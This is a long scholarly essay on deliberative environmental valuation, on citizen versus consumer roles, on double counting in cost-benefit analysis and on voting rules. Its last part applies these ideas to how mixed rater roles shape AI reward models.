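In most of the experiments Spash reviews, people state their own willingness to pay, take part in a discussion, and then state it again. Kenyon and Hanley's valuation workshops for the Ettrick floodplain are the simplest case. Of the 44 participants, 34 per cent (about 15 people) said at the start that they didn't know what they would pay. After the discussion, only two of them gave a definite answer, and 14 per cent of all participants revised their answers.

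If discussion mainly helped people find out what they already wanted, more of those 15 should have settled on a sum. The questionnaire asked for a donation without telling people whose interests to consider, so the workshop could test whether unframed answers change after discussion, and a few did. It is unclear what the revisions meant, because the organisers asked neither framed question and no comparison group answered twice without talking. Participants may also have wanted to stand by a sum they had written down earlier in the same meeting.

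Spash also discusses a Scottish study of wild goose conservation by Macmillan and colleagues, who held two one-hour meetings a week apart. Participants offered less than respondents to an ordinary survey, and the researchers could explain 36 per cent of the variation in the amounts offered, compared with 17 per cent in the survey. A better fit often means less noise, but the researchers also worried that people would use the extra time to work out a "fair" donation instead of their maximum, and they wanted moderators to counter this. People who work out a fair share are reasoning much like Nyborg's citizen with shared responsibility. The moderators' job was therefore partly to keep participants answering as consumers, and if they succeeded, the results would not show a shift to the citizen role.

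In another Scottish study, about wind power and red kites, the first and last sums people said they would pay were strongly correlated. This suggests that few people changed their position relative to others. Spash takes it as a sign that discussion had little impact on willingness to pay, but the sums could still have risen or fallen together, as those of the five river households did.

Discussion has also changed how many people refuse to trade nature for money, though not in a consistent direction. In a Nigerian study by Urama and Hodge, about 10 per cent of participants at first refused on ethical grounds. Participants then attended five one-hour sessions on consecutive days about the damage irrigation was doing to soil, water, health and wildlife. Most of those who had refused changed their minds, and average willingness to pay rose. Spash objects that the sessions repeated the case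 for action day after day, which is closer to instruction than to deliberation.

In Iceland, Lienhoop and Macmillan asked people what compensation they would need for a dam in a wilderness area, then sent them home for a week with information to read and discuss. Several people who had first named a sum afterwards said that no sum would be enough. Spash estimates that they made up between a fifth and a quarter of those asked about compensation. A researcher who hoped that time and information would help people accept money for the loss would have to count these answers as failures. On Sagoff's view, these people had realized that the question was the wrong one to ask. But an altruist who adds up everybody's losses could also refuse any sum, and none of these people had to say whose loss they had in mind.

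### A question about one's own life

If discussion often turns consumers into citizens, it should have less effect when the organisers and other members keep everyone to a question about their own life. Stein, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting*, tested how discussion affected answers to such a question. They recruited 15 people in England who were not health professionals and met them five times over six months. The group valued 41 descriptions of ill health from conditions such as eczema, heart failure and multiple sclerosis. The researchers stressed that each person should imagine the effects on their own life.

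Participants valued states of health using the standard gamble. A person imagines living in the described state, then considers a gamble that offers full health with some probability and death otherwise. The state's value to her is the probability at which she finds the gamble and the state equally good. If she would accept the gamble only when the chance of full health was at least 90 per cent, the state is worth 0.90 to her.

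Each person first gave a value alone. The researchers then showed the group all the values and invited people to explain theirs. Afterwards anyone could revise their answers, but the group did not have to agree. People changed 16 of the 441 answers, or 3.6 per cent. Seven of the 15 members made at least one change, and one person made five. The changes raised the group's mean by 0.005 on average, and no difference was statistically significant. The spread hardly narrowed either. In the 14 descriptions for which someone changed an answer, the largest fall in the standard deviation was from 0.21 to 0.16.

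The experiment could have shown narrower answers or movement in the consumer's answers, and it found almost none of either. That counts against the idea that discussion generally removes a lot of noise, but the experiment was a weak test. Participants each had an hour's training and a refresher at every meeting, so there may have been little noise left to remove. The discussions were short and came immediately after people had committed to their answers on paper. With so few people, even the largest change in a mean, from 0.75 to 0.83, had little better than an even chance of reaching significance.

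In interviews afterwards, people said that discussion reassured them and helped them apply the method properly. One said that when a member admitted thinking about a scenario from another point of view, the rest would "all chime in" and tell him he wasn't supposed to do that. The group was enforcing the consumer frame, much as a jury might enforce the citizen frame. So discussion does not by itself push people towards the public interest, and the rules that members believe they are following may matter more.

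Stein and colleagues contrast their results with a focus-group study by Dolan and colleagues, who asked people how a health service should spend its money and found that discussion did change their views. Stein and colleagues suggest that participants in that study considered many things that are irrelevant to valuing one's own health. Both results are what we would expect if discussion mostly affects judgments about the community. But the studies also differ in their participants, topic and length of discussion, and a spending question gives people much more to learn from each other.

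Repetition alone may make answers steadier. In one study that Stein and colleagues describe, 92 Australians valued health states three times in five weeks without any group discussion, and there was some evidence that individuals' answers varied less over time. A booklet that encouraged some of them to reflect on their earlier answers made no detectable difference. If people give steadier answers after a workshop than before it, the cause may therefore be practice rather than discussion.

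### Information first, then talk

Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer analysed a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue to find out when jurors' opinions change. The jury had an information phase and a formal discussion phase. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), they report that the jurors' attitudes changed more in response to the information than to the discussion. They attribute much of this to "deliberation within", the thinking that people do privately while they listen.

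Their finding fits poorly with accounts in which giving reasons to strangers changes people's role, because most of the change came before jurors had to give any. It fits better with learning, or with Goodin's suggestion that the setting alone can prompt people to think as citizens. The analysis can't distinguish between these two explanations because the jurors knew they were jurors throughout the information phase. The order of the phases also matters, because if people revise their views most when a subject is new to them, whichever phase comes first will appear to have the larger effect. A researcher could check this by having a second jury discuss the subject before receiving the information.

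*Addressing awareness gaps in environmental valuation* reports a Scottish choice experiment in which people chose between ways of managing the shoreline of the Inner Forth. Their preferences moved apart after they learned about the issues. After they discussed the issues, their preferences for the two most important features of the shoreline came together again. Willingness to pay fell substantially over the two stages.

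This is the clearest evidence that discussion can narrow the spread of answers, though it also indicates that information can widen it. A researcher who measured the spread only at the beginning and the end might therefore have seen little change. The narrowing could mean that people made fewer mistakes, had started to answer the same question, or were following one another. The fall in willingness to pay doesn't show which explanation is right, because an angler who starts to think about his neighbours' bills would also offer less.

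One of the experiments that Spash reviews, by Shapansky and colleagues, shows how hard it is to draw conclusions from small samples. Eleven people in a forestry community met three times at monthly intervals and helped to design a choice experiment, 13 others met once, and 19 received the questionnaire by post with no discussion. The group that met three times gave sums similar to those of the postal group, but the group that met once differed from both.

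### What participants say about their own change of mind

Researchers can also ask people why they changed. In 2017, 24 Dutch citizens spent three weekends discussing which treatments public health insurance should pay for. The cases ranged from braces for teenagers to a very expensive drug for a rare disease. For *The Dutch Citizen Forum on Public Reimbursement of Healthcare* (2020), Jansen, Baltussen and colleagues interviewed eight of the participants at home before and after the discussions.

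The participants' views on money changed most. Beforehand, several of the eight thought the health budget was large enough to pay for all basic care, or that the government could enlarge it, and two thought it wrong to consider costs when a patient's life was at risk. Afterwards, all eight accepted that the budget could not cover everything. One said she still felt everyone should get help but no longer thought it realistic.

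This is a large change of opinion but not obviously a change of role. The interviewers asked about public decisions both times, and people were already talking about fairness and the needs of the population before the forum. They seem to have answered as citizens throughout, but to have considered the budget only after they met a health economist. In Nyborg's terms, they learned something about the modelling exercise a citizen has to do. An unframed question about their own treatment might have revealed more, but nobody asked one.

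Seven of the eight credited the close discussion of cases and other people's questions, five credited the experts, and three said that other participants' personal stories had changed the weight they gave to some arguments. These influences moved people in different directions. After hearing such stories, one woman decided that a doctor's opinion could be enough to justify paying for a treatment when scientific evidence couldn't settle the choice. Another, who had thought that patients' own reports were enough, now wanted the government to save money by refusing treatments that lacked evidence. If discussion had only reduced noise, people would not have switched positions in opposite directions.

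Jansen and colleagues note that nobody used the term "common good". Some theorists treat references to the common good as a mark of deliberative reasoning, though people can reason about everybody's interests without using the phrase. A more serious limit of the interviews is that people often don't know what changed their minds, and they may credit an argument because it is a more respectable cause than a wish to agree with new friends. One participant said that bonding over the weekends had made other people's opinions seem more reasonable. The researchers didn't test what anyone had learned. In a parallel study, participants ranked statements about health care before and after the forum, and their support for setting priorities and considering costs generally increased. This agrees with the interviews but doesn't show what caused the change either.

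Organizers may also tell participants directly which role to take. *Do consumer voices in health‐care citizens' juries matter?* (Krinks, Kendall and colleagues, 2015) reviews what researchers know about personal experience in health juries. Gavin Mooney, an economist who ran many of the Australian juries, told jurors that they were there as citizens and that he didn't want to hear about their families' health. When a juror on one of his juries mentioned the local hospital, another juror repeated the rule. Many members of the UK's Citizens' Council, which advises the country's health-care assessment body, told personal stories, but members came to regard these as out of place without any such instruction.

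We can't tell from these juries whether discussion itself shifts people into the role of citizen, because the organiser tells them to speak as citizens and the other jurors enforce it. A citizen's verdict at the end shows that they followed the instruction. Krinks and colleagues doubt that jurors can separate the roles of citizen and patient even then, because a juror who isn't allowed to mention her cancer can still be thinking of it when she votes. They also cite a comparison of two UK juries in which people with personal experience of a health problem were more sympathetic when questioning the patients who gave evidence. Jurors who speak as citizens may therefore vote partly as patients, and a transcript wouldn't reveal it.

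### Following the group

The village accounts and workshop reports do not establish how much people simply go along with others. In *Effects of controversial contexts on opinion changes through discussion*, Souma, Shibata and colleagues (2026) studied opinion change in a laboratory using a divisive public issue. After the 2011 nuclear accident in Fukushima, the Japanese government collected about 14 million cubic metres of contaminated soil and stored it in two towns there. By law it must dispose of the soil elsewhere by 2045, but it has not chosen a site.

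The researchers put 128 students into 32 groups of four and asked each group to decide whether to approve disposal outside the prefecture. Half the groups were competitive and had to refute opposing opinions, while the rest were cooperative and had to think through the points for and against together. The researchers expected the cooperative groups to change their average opinion more and to end up with more similar views. Opinion change did not differ significantly between the two kinds of group, but the cooperative groups rated their decisions more highly. In the competitive groups, people whose original opinion had lost tended to be less satisfied.

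Every group in this experiment talked, so the experiment can't show how much discussion itself changed opinions. It found no detectable difference between two ways of talking. The question was also a public one throughout. Souma and colleagues mention earlier experiments that bear more directly on conformity. In those, opinions about reusing mildly contaminated soil tended to become more favourable whichever group people were in, while opinions about disposal outside Fukushima moved up or down depending on what the group decided.

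The first pattern looks more like learning or a shared change of role, while the second looks like conformity. Both happened with one topic and similar participants, so a researcher can't assume that conformity is always present or always absent. Even if groups consistently shift in one direction, conformity could be the cause, because most of them may have started with a majority on the same side.

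Souma and colleagues also cite an analysis of 21 Deliberative Polls. In these events, a random sample of people answer a survey, receive balanced information, talk in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. Opinions within groups became modestly but consistently more alike.

The effect of deliberation also depends on how researchers combine the members' answers. In *Valuation of ecosystem services and social choice*, Maki Sy, Figuières and colleagues (2024) describe workshops in which citizens assessed 20 benefits of the Palavas lagoons on the French Mediterranean coast. The researchers compared the group's preferences with and without deliberation. Each time, they combined the answers using both a rapid appraisal method designed for such benefits and Majority Judgement, in which people grade each item on a fixed scale of merit. Deliberation had its strongest effect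 under the rapid appraisal method.

How much a group's view appears to change after discussion depends partly on how individual answers are combined. Majority Judgement uses the middle grade, which doesn't move when someone changes an item from "good" to "excellent" unless she crosses the middle. A method that responds to every such change would show a larger change from the same discussion. Maki Sy and colleagues used the same two rules before and after discussion, so readers can see which part of the difference comes from the rule, but not whether participants were thinking of their own use of the lagoons or of everyone's.

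### How many can separate role shift from its rivals

The European research project VALSE came closest to testing this question directly, but the researchers abandoned the test. In the 1990s, the project held citizens' juries, including one on the future of former wetlands, and ran contingent valuation surveys of the same environmental change. Spash, who carried out the survey part, says the original aim was to test how group deliberation affected individual willingness to pay. The researchers ended up treating the two parts separately because the jury's open-ended conclusions were too different from the closed question that experts had written for the survey.

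The organisers had given the jury a different task from the survey's, so the mismatch doesn't show how the jurors would have answered the survey question after their discussion. The jury's failure to produce a better version of the survey's number is therefore not clear support for Sagoff. The later experiments solve this problem by asking the same kind of question before and after discussion, but most of them also change something else or leave out the comparison needed to interpret the change.

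| Experiment | Role in the question | Sign it could have shown | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water directive workshops (2007) | Own well-being or collective criteria | Framed answers moving | A question that names no role |
| Earlier workshops with two groups of twelve (2006) | Own interest, then the community | Framed answers moving | Anyone who answered for the community without discussion |
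| Cidacos juries | Own interest twice, then citizen | Consumer answers moving | Jurors who clearly answered as consumers |
| Ettrick workshops | None named | Unframed answers moving | Framed questions, and people who answered twice without talking |
| Inner Forth shoreline | Not the object of the test | Narrower spread | A way to tell agreement from fewer errors |
| Health scenarios | Own life | Narrower spread, consumer answers moving | A citizen's question |
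| Dutch forum interviews | Public decisions | Citizen answers moving | A personal question, and a comparison group |
| Fukushima soil | Public decision | Narrower spread, citizen answers moving | Groups that didn't talk |

None of these experiments can separate role shift from all the competing explanations. The 2007 workshops come closest because they treat the setting and the criterion separately. They can show that people choose differently when a researcher asks them to consider the community, but the Finnish survey had already shown this without a workshop. Role shift also requires that discussion lead people to consider the community without being asked, and only an unframed question can test that.

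Some of the experiments are still good evidence against particular explanations. The health scenarios make it unlikely that a short discussion removes much noise from trained people's answers. The opposite changes among the Dutch participants and the refusals in Iceland are hard to explain as noise reduction. In the Ettrick workshops, about one person in seven revised an unframed answer. If everyone who changed role also changed their sum, that is a rough upper limit on how many people changed role there.

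## Adding the answers up, and what each kind is good for

Most of the experiments produced a list of amounts of money, and nobody knows which came from people thinking as citizens. A council that wants a single value for its river will usually add them up anyway. In the trout village, this can go badly wrong even though every villager answers sincerely.

Restocking the river is worth 1,000 euros there, 50 to each of the 20 anglers and nothing to the other 80 villagers. The answers add up to 1,000 if everyone answers as a consumer, and also if everyone answers as a citizen who assumes equal payments and says 10. But if the anglers answer as consumers and their neighbours as citizens, the total is 1,000 from the anglers plus 800 from the neighbours, or 1,800. The neighbours get nothing from the trout, so their 800 euros counts the anglers' enjoyment a second time. A council that paid 1,500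 for the trout on this evidence would leave the village 500 euros worse off. If instead the anglers answer as citizens and their neighbours as consumers, the anglers say 10, the neighbours say 0, and the total is 200.

If a is the share of anglers who answer as citizens and b is the share of the other villagers who do, the total is

1,000 + 800 × (b − a)

The total is therefore correct whenever the two groups take the citizen's role equally often. Mixed answers distort it only if a person's role depends on what she stands to gain. Nyborg suggests this may happen, because people are perhaps more likely to take a personal view when they gain more by it. This is her assumption, not a finding, but it would move the village's total towards 1,800.

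Discussion could then make the total worse before making it better. If a workshop led a quarter of the anglers and three quarters of their neighbours to answer as citizens, the total would rise from 1,000 to 1,400. It would return to 1,000 once the same share of both groups answered as citizens, for example if further discussion led everybody to do so.

### Two people and one small project

The village example depends on convenient numbers, but Nyborg shows that the problem remains under the assumptions most favourable to cost-benefit analysis. She imagines a society of two people, I and II, and a small improvement in something they share. A euro matters equally to both, and both think society's welfare is the sum of their well-being. Let p_I and p_II be what the improvement is worth to each in their own life, so the correct total is p_I + p_II.

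Person I answers as a consumer and says p_I. Person II answers as a citizen with sole responsibility, who assumes that nobody else will pay. She counts his gain as fully as her own and says p_I + p_II. An economist who adds the two answers gets

p_I + (p_I + p_II) = 2p_I + p_II

Person I's interests count double, although neither person thinks they should. If the improvement is worth 30 euros to Person I and 10 to the other person, the economist counts the 30 twice and finds benefits of 70 euros instead of 40.

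If person II assumed they would both pay the same amount, she would say half of p_I + p_II, and the economist's total would be 1.5p_I + 0.5p_II. That gives 50 euros in the same example, but only 30 if she gains 30 and he gains 10, so the total can be too high or too low.

Getting everybody to answer as citizens helps only if they also make the same assumption about who pays. If all 100 villagers imagined paying alone for a project worth 1,000 euros, each would offer 1,000 euros and the total would be 100,000.

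Nyborg answers colleagues who think motives don't matter by pointing out that the economist's total matches neither person's view of how much better off society would be. She compares the exercise to asking people the price of an item they recently picked up in a grocery shop and adding up their answers. Every price may be accurate, but the total is of no interest to anyone.

### When altruism counts a benefit twice

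The economist Paul Milgrom proposed leaving what he called altruistic value out of the benefits. This works in Nyborg's two-person society, because removing II's concern for I leaves p_I + p_II. It works less well in the trout village, where an angler who answered 10 euros as a citizen would have to raise her answer to 50, and telling her to leave something out would not get her to do that. Nyborg concludes that researchers would have to get people to take a personal point of view, which is harder than asking them to ignore certain considerations.

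However, whether altruism distorts the decision depends on the type of altruism, as Ovaskainen and Kniivilä explain, drawing on work by the economists Johansson and McConnell.

Suppose the villagers are non-paternalistic altruists, who also count each other's taxes, and each values another person's euro at a tenth of her own. They share the project's cost, C, equally. The villagers' own net gains add up to 1,000 − C. Each villager also gains a tenth of what the other 99 gain, so the total including altruism is

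(1,000 − C) × (1 + 99 × 0.1) = 10.9 × (1,000 − C)

Altruism makes a project's net gain or loss look almost eleven times as large, but it can't turn one into the other, because people's concern for others covers their costs as well as their benefits. If the researcher tells these villagers that everyone will pay the same, their answers add up to 1,000. If each imagines paying alone, the answers add up to 10,900, and a council that compares this figure with a bill of 5,000 will approve a project worth 1,000.

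Paternalistic altruists' answers add up to 10,900 even when they know that everyone will pay, because each subtracts only her own bill. This kind of altruism raises measured benefits and makes approval more likely.

Mixed altruists value the benefit other people get from the resource, minus what those people pay to use it. If each angler had to buy a 20-euro permit, a mixed altruist would count a benefit of 30 euros per angler instead of 50. She would presumably ignore a general tax, since nobody pays it in order to fish. Her effect on the total would therefore depend partly on how the council raised the money.

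Ovaskainen and Kniivilä expect these types to occur together in practice, and they could not tell which types their own citizen wording had encouraged. They thought concern about double counting would be justified if anyone added up those answers, because the more plausible types favour approval.

The second count isn't always a mistake, because a villager who is happier when his neighbours fish gains something himself. Nyborg adds in a footnote that an analyst who includes some altruism in the benefits may have to include it in the costs too.

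### Matching the question to the decision

Researchers can avoid some of this trouble by first establishing how the council will use the figure. Ovaskainen and Kniivilä recommend the mean of consumers' answers for cost-benefit analysis and the median of citizens' answers as a stand-in for a vote.

The mean suits cost-benefit analysis because multiplying it by the number of people gives the total benefit. Economists compare this total with the cost using the Kaldor–Hicks test, which a project passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually do so. The median suits a vote because it is the tax at which half the voters would still say yes.

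Suppose restocking costs 800 euros, or 8 per villager. The mean consumer answer and the median citizen answer are both 10, so the project passes either way. Using the median for consumer answers and the mean for citizen answers can mislead. The median consumer answer is 0, because most villagers don't fish, so the project would fail. If five citizens imagined paying alone and offered 1,000 each while the other 95 offered 10, the mean citizen answer would be 59.50 euros, although the median would still be 10.

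In Finland, the two recommended pairings, the consumer mean and the citizen median, led to the same conclusion. Protecting the land would cost an estimated 10 euros or so per person per year in forgone development, and both measures exceeded that: the consumer mean was 42 euros and the citizen median was at least 68. But the consumer median was only about 8 euros, so protection would probably have lost narrowly if the same people had voted purely in their own interest.

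The citizen median is also hard to interpret unless researchers know what respondents took into account. If the Finnish citizens considered other people's benefits but not their costs, the median had to exceed 10 euros to justify protection. If they had already allowed for the costs, any median above zero was enough. Ovaskainen and Kniivilä couldn't tell which applied, but the median was above 10 euros, so it justified protection either way.

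They were fortunate that the pairings agreed. In the river town the pairings would disagree, because the consumers' 20 euros is below the 40-euro cost per household and the citizens' 60 euros is above it. Choosing the right statistic for each question doesn't tell the council which question to base its decision on.

### Voting and consent

*Democratic valuation (DV)* (2016) argues that valuation surveys run into difficulty because they try to find the most each person would pay. It says researchers then have to describe invented prices and implausible rules for carrying out the project, and that they combine the answers in a way that is inconsistent with people's political rights. The paper's alternative, democratic valuation, asks people which level of public spending they prefer, as in a referendum with several proposals, and takes the median.

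Suppose the village council offers restocking at 0, 5, 10 or 20 euros per head, with more trout for more money. Thirty villagers prefer to spend nothing, 25 prefer 5 euros, 30 prefer 10 and 15 prefer 20. The median is 5 euros, which implies a value of 500 euros for the village. If those who prefer to spend nothing would choose 5 euros over 10, and those who prefer 10 or 20 would choose 5 over nothing, the 5-euro proposal beats the 10-euro one by 55 votes to 45 and beats spending nothing by 70 to 30.

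In a referendum, each voter has the same influence however rich she is or however much she cares. Ignoring how much voters care is a weakness, because a majority with weak preferences always defeats a minority with strong ones, as Sager (2012) points out in *Cost-benefit Analysis in Participatory Planning*. If the trout plan cost 5 euros per person and everyone voted as a consumer, the 80 villagers who don't fish would defeat it. They would save 400 euros in total, while the anglers would lose 900 euros in net benefit.

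A group could instead decide by agreement. Howarth and Wilson argue in *A Theoretical Approach to Deliberative Valuation* that groups using consent-based rules may combine their members' values in a way that differs systematically from the addition used in cost-benefit analysis. They draw on cooperative game theory, the mathematical study of how people who gain by working together might share that gain.

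If the trout cost 8 euros per villager and every villager can veto the plan, 80 consumers will refuse an equal tax. But they have no reason to refuse if the anglers pay the full 800 euros. Each angler would pay 40 euros and still be 10 euros better off. The group's decision therefore includes who pays, which adding up individual answers leaves out.

| How the village decides on trout costing 800 euros | All answer as consumers | All answer as citizens who assume equal payments |
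|---|---|---|
| Adding up the sums | Build (1,000 against 800) | Build (1,000 against 800) |
| Majority vote on 8 euros each | Reject (20 votes to 80) | Build (100 votes to 0) |
| Unanimous consent to 8 euros each | Reject | Build |
| Unanimous consent, with the group deciding who pays | Build, if the anglers pay enough | Build |

In this village, adding the answers gives the same result whether people answer as citizens or as consumers, as long as nobody mixes the two roles. The result of a vote on an equal tax, however, depends entirely on the role. Democratic valuation therefore avoids adding unlike answers, but to predict or interpret the result, a researcher would still need to know how people saw themselves when they voted.

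Unanimity also gives a stubborn member the power to block the project or demand a larger share of the gain. Sager advises planners not to push hard for consensus, which can be repressive in places with a history of excluding minorities. He also thinks disagreements give officials useful information.

### Sums that belong to the group

A figure agreed by a group may measure something other than what an individual would pay. Spash (2007), in *Deliberative Monetary Valuation (DMV) in Theory*, argues that group settings introduce a social willingness to pay, which differs from the total of individual values, and that few people seem to have noticed this. He divides the results of such exercises into individual values, which may be exchange values, charitable contributions or fair prices, and social values, which may be speculative, expressive or arbitrated. The kind of value depends on the setting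 and on how the researchers run the process.

The angler's 50 euros, the most she would pay, is an exchange value, while her neighbour's 10 euros looks more like a fair price. Both are individual payments, but adding them together mixes two kinds of value, which led to the 1,800 figure. If a village jury arbitrates between its members and settles on 1,000 euros for the trout, that amount is already for the whole village. Treating it as one person's payment and multiplying it by 100 would overstate the village's value by a factor of 100.

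Some researchers set out to collect social values. *Deliberative Democratic Monetary Valuation to implement the Ecosystem Approach* uses Habermas's ideas to design groups that arrive at a social willingness to pay. It contrasts this approach with adding discussion to an ordinary survey technique and collecting people's deliberated preferences.

In *Deliberative monetary valuation*, Lo and Spash criticise both economists who want better-informed consumers and critics who want public-spirited citizens for encouraging participants' values to converge. They argue that practitioners currently decide largely in advance which values count and exclude the rest. They would let participants decide how much importance money should have, in a process that leads to an "agreement to pay".

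Under such an agreement, an angler might accept a 10-euro tax because she wants trout, a café owner because he wants visitors, and a third villager because he thinks the river has a right to its fish. The 10 euros would be the tax they had all agreed to and wouldn't measure how much better off any of them would be, so an economist would have no reason to add it to the other benefits in a cost-benefit analysis. The participants might also decide that money was the wrong measure and name no sum, which would leave the council with a recommendation but no figure to compare with the cost.

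### Which answers should decide

The philosopher Henry Richardson, whom Sager cites, argues that public decisions should rest on citizen judgments. If elected assemblies have the authority to set a community's goals, planners should evaluate projects against the goals that the assemblies work out through deliberation, not the preferences that individuals reveal in markets or surveys.

Sager adds that cost-benefit analysis treats preferences as fixed before planning begins. Large Norwegian road projects often take eight years or more to plan. In that time people learn what each route would cost and destroy, and may come to rank the routes quite differently, but the analysis need not reflect these changes.

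The amounts consumers offer also depend on what they can afford. A rich angler might offer 50 euros for a pleasure that a poor one values just as much but would pay only 5 for, and an economist who adds their answers gives the rich angler's pleasure ten times the weight. Nyborg argues more generally that, even if everyone answers as a consumer, the total measures society's welfare only if a euro matters equally to everyone and people accept a plain sum of well-being as the goal. A citizen who thinks poor people's interests should count for more can give them more weight in her answer.

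People sometimes object to a project for reasons unrelated to their own gain. Sager imagines local drivers who would save time on a new road but oppose it because a politician promised to postpone it, or because it violates some group's rights. An economist who values only their saved time will miss these objections. Sager's list also includes a less high-minded reason, that some unpopular big shot stands to gain.

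Citizen answers, however, can hide who bears the cost. An official who receives 100 identical answers of 10 euros can't tell that 80 villagers will pay and get nothing. Consumer answers show that with a tax of 8 euros, each angler gains 42 euros and everybody else loses 8. The official can then decide how much each group's interests should count and work out a citizen's answer herself, but she couldn't work out the individual gains and losses from the citizen answers.

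She has to see the separate answers to do this, because the total also hides the distribution. Sager criticises cost-benefit analysis for the same reason, since the Kaldor–Hicks test does not require anyone to compensate the losers. He wants evaluations to set out the consequences for each affected group, such as a project's users and the people who live beside it.

Disregarding consumer answers can also be paternalistic. Some scholars argue that poverty, poor education or damaged self-respect can distort people's preferences, and that analysts should correct for this. Sager finds it hard to defend planners who invite people to take part and then don't trust them to know what is good for them. He adds that powerful members can distort the results of group discussion, so people's "willingness to say" doesn't obviously deserve more confidence than their willingness to pay.

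The strength of this objection depends on who makes the citizen judgment. If the river family votes for a tax that leaves it worse off, it overrides only its own interests, and nobody is being paternalistic toward it. But a jury of 12 that recommends the same tax for 10,000 households is making a judgment in which nearly all of them have had no part. A council that follows the jury therefore has more need than one that holds a referendum to know what the works would do for each household's own life.

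Sager proposes, as a compromise, letting people form their values in discussion and then including the results in the analysis. He thinks this could bring in citizens' concerns that the analysis otherwise leaves out, and make people more willing to accept the decision. But if discussion has led some participants to answer as citizens, including their sums brings back the double counting. This is more likely the more the discussion broadens their outlook.

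Sager also discusses a proposal by the economist Mark Lutz that keeps the steps separate. Lutz would first check whether a project is consistent with people's rights, then examine its effect on basic human needs, and compare costs and benefits only if both results were favourable. Citizens could make the first two judgments, and consumers' sums would count only in the third step. A sewage works that left one district without safe water would fail before anybody asked what the other districts would pay for it. In the trout village, restocking threatens neither rights nor basic needs, so the decision would rest on the consumers' 1,000 euros.

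## The role people take when they judge AI answers

Developers who fit a reward model also have to combine answers that people may have given in different roles, though each answer is a choice between two replies instead of a sum of money. Suppose a mother asks an AI system to write a letter to a school that has more applicants than places and gives priority to children with health problems. Her son has mild asthma. Reply A makes the asthma sound serious, and reply B describes it accurately. Someone who imagines being the mother may prefer A, because it gives the boy a better chance of getting a place. Someone who imagines every parent using the same system may prefer B, because if all the letters exaggerate, the school can't tell which children most need a place.

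### From choices to scores

A reward model gives each reply a score, r. Developers usually assume that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The Finnish researchers' curve for the share of people willing to pay a given tax has the same shape. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a gap of 4 gives 98 per cent. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry–Luce model.

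Developers start with a model whose scores are arbitrary. For each pair, they use the formula to calculate the probability of the choice the person made, and they adjust the model to make these probabilities as high as possible across all the pairs. If 100 people compare the two letters and 73 choose A, the best fit gives A a probability of 0.73, so the gap between their scores is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. In general, if a share p of people choose A, the fitted gap is ln(p/(1 − p)).

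Suppose people judging as consumers have a gap of +1 between the letters, so 73 per cent of them choose A, while people judging as citizens have a gap of −1, so 27 per cent choose A. The ratings don't record which role each person took. If 70 per cent of the ratings come from consumers, the share choosing A is 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.27, or 59 per cent, and the fitted gap is ln(0.59/0.41), or about +0.37.

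| Ratings that come from consumers | Share choosing A | Gap the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 73% | +1 |
| 70% | 59% | +0.37 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 41% | −0.37 |
| 0% | 27% | −1 |

With an even mixture, the model scores the two letters as equally good, though neither consumers nor citizens are indifferent between them. Collecting more ratings would only make the estimate of zero difference more precise. Researchers couldn't detect the problem from the ratings, because people who all found the letters equally good would also produce a 50 per cent split.

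The mixture of roles can also change when nobody's opinion does. Suppose a developer replaces ratings from users, 70 per cent of whom judge as consumers, with ratings from paid workers, 30 per cent of whom judge as consumers. The gap moves from +0.37 to −0.37, and the developer might conclude that the two groups have different tastes or that one of them is careless.

Suppose a third reply, C, is an accurate letter that puts the asthma in the opening line. Consumers score A at 0.5, C at 0.4 and B at −0.5, and citizens score B at 0.5, C at 0.4 and A at −0.5. In an even mixture of the two groups, raters prefer C to each of the other letters 59 per cent of the time, so the reward model ranks C first although neither group does. C may be a sensible compromise, but it ranks first because of the proportions of the mixture, and no rater had to weigh the boy's chances against those of other children.

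Fitting the formula to each person separately solves part of the problem. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) does this for 2,387 people from Community Alignment, a dataset of more than 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries. Such estimates can distinguish people who always judge as citizens from people who always judge as consumers. But someone who judges recipes as a consumer and political answers as a citizen still gets a single set of preferences that mixes the two roles.

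### Which role each signal invites

Users often rate replies to their own requests, which encourages them to judge as consumers. A mother who requested a letter knows whether it is what she wanted, but nothing in the rating task prompts her to consider the other parents.

Clicks and return visits also come from people acting for themselves, but they record what people did, which may differ from what they would call good for them. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 49 per cent of respondents mentioned truthfulness when asked what they want from AI, more than twice as many as mentioned any other value. Yet according to *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), several experiments have found that people trust and prefer sycophantic replies, which flatter them or agree with them too readily.

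If a developer finds that users' clicks conflict with their stated wishes, that doesn't by itself show that the stated wishes are those of citizens rather than consumers. A woman may want an honest opinion of her business plan purely for her own sake and still return to the assistant that praises it. She answers as a consumer both times, once on reflection and once in the moment. Norton's addict is similar, since he wants the drug and also wants to be rid of it.

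Paid raters may work from a company's written guidelines, and then they judge as neither citizens nor consumers. A driving examiner applies the rules without considering whether she enjoyed the ride or whether the speed limit is wise. Similarly, if the guidelines forbid replies that mislead schools, the rater should choose B whatever she thinks of the rule.

OpenAI has built an automatic judge that works like such a rater. *Collective alignment* (2025) used a reasoning model to rank replies according to OpenAI's Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". OpenAI acknowledges that the document leaves room for interpretation and that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its reading. The people who supplied those preferences answered as consumers, as citizens or in some other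 role, and that role may affect the rankings wherever the rules are vague. A human rater would presumably fill such gaps with her own view.

Surveys about how AI should behave towards everyone invite people to answer as citizens. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025), quoting two other scholars, write that such questions require respondents to have a "self-image" as a "member of an imagined public". They add that ordinary polls collect opinions that people haven't examined or justified to each other.

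| Signal | What the person does | Role it invites | What can blur the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of one's own chat | Judges a reply to her own request | Consumer | Concern about how others might use the reply |
| Clicks and return visits | Uses the system again, or doesn't | Consumer | Habit, and enjoyment she wouldn't endorse |
| Ranking by "own preference" | Judges replies to somebody else's request | Unclear | She can side with the asker or with the people affected |
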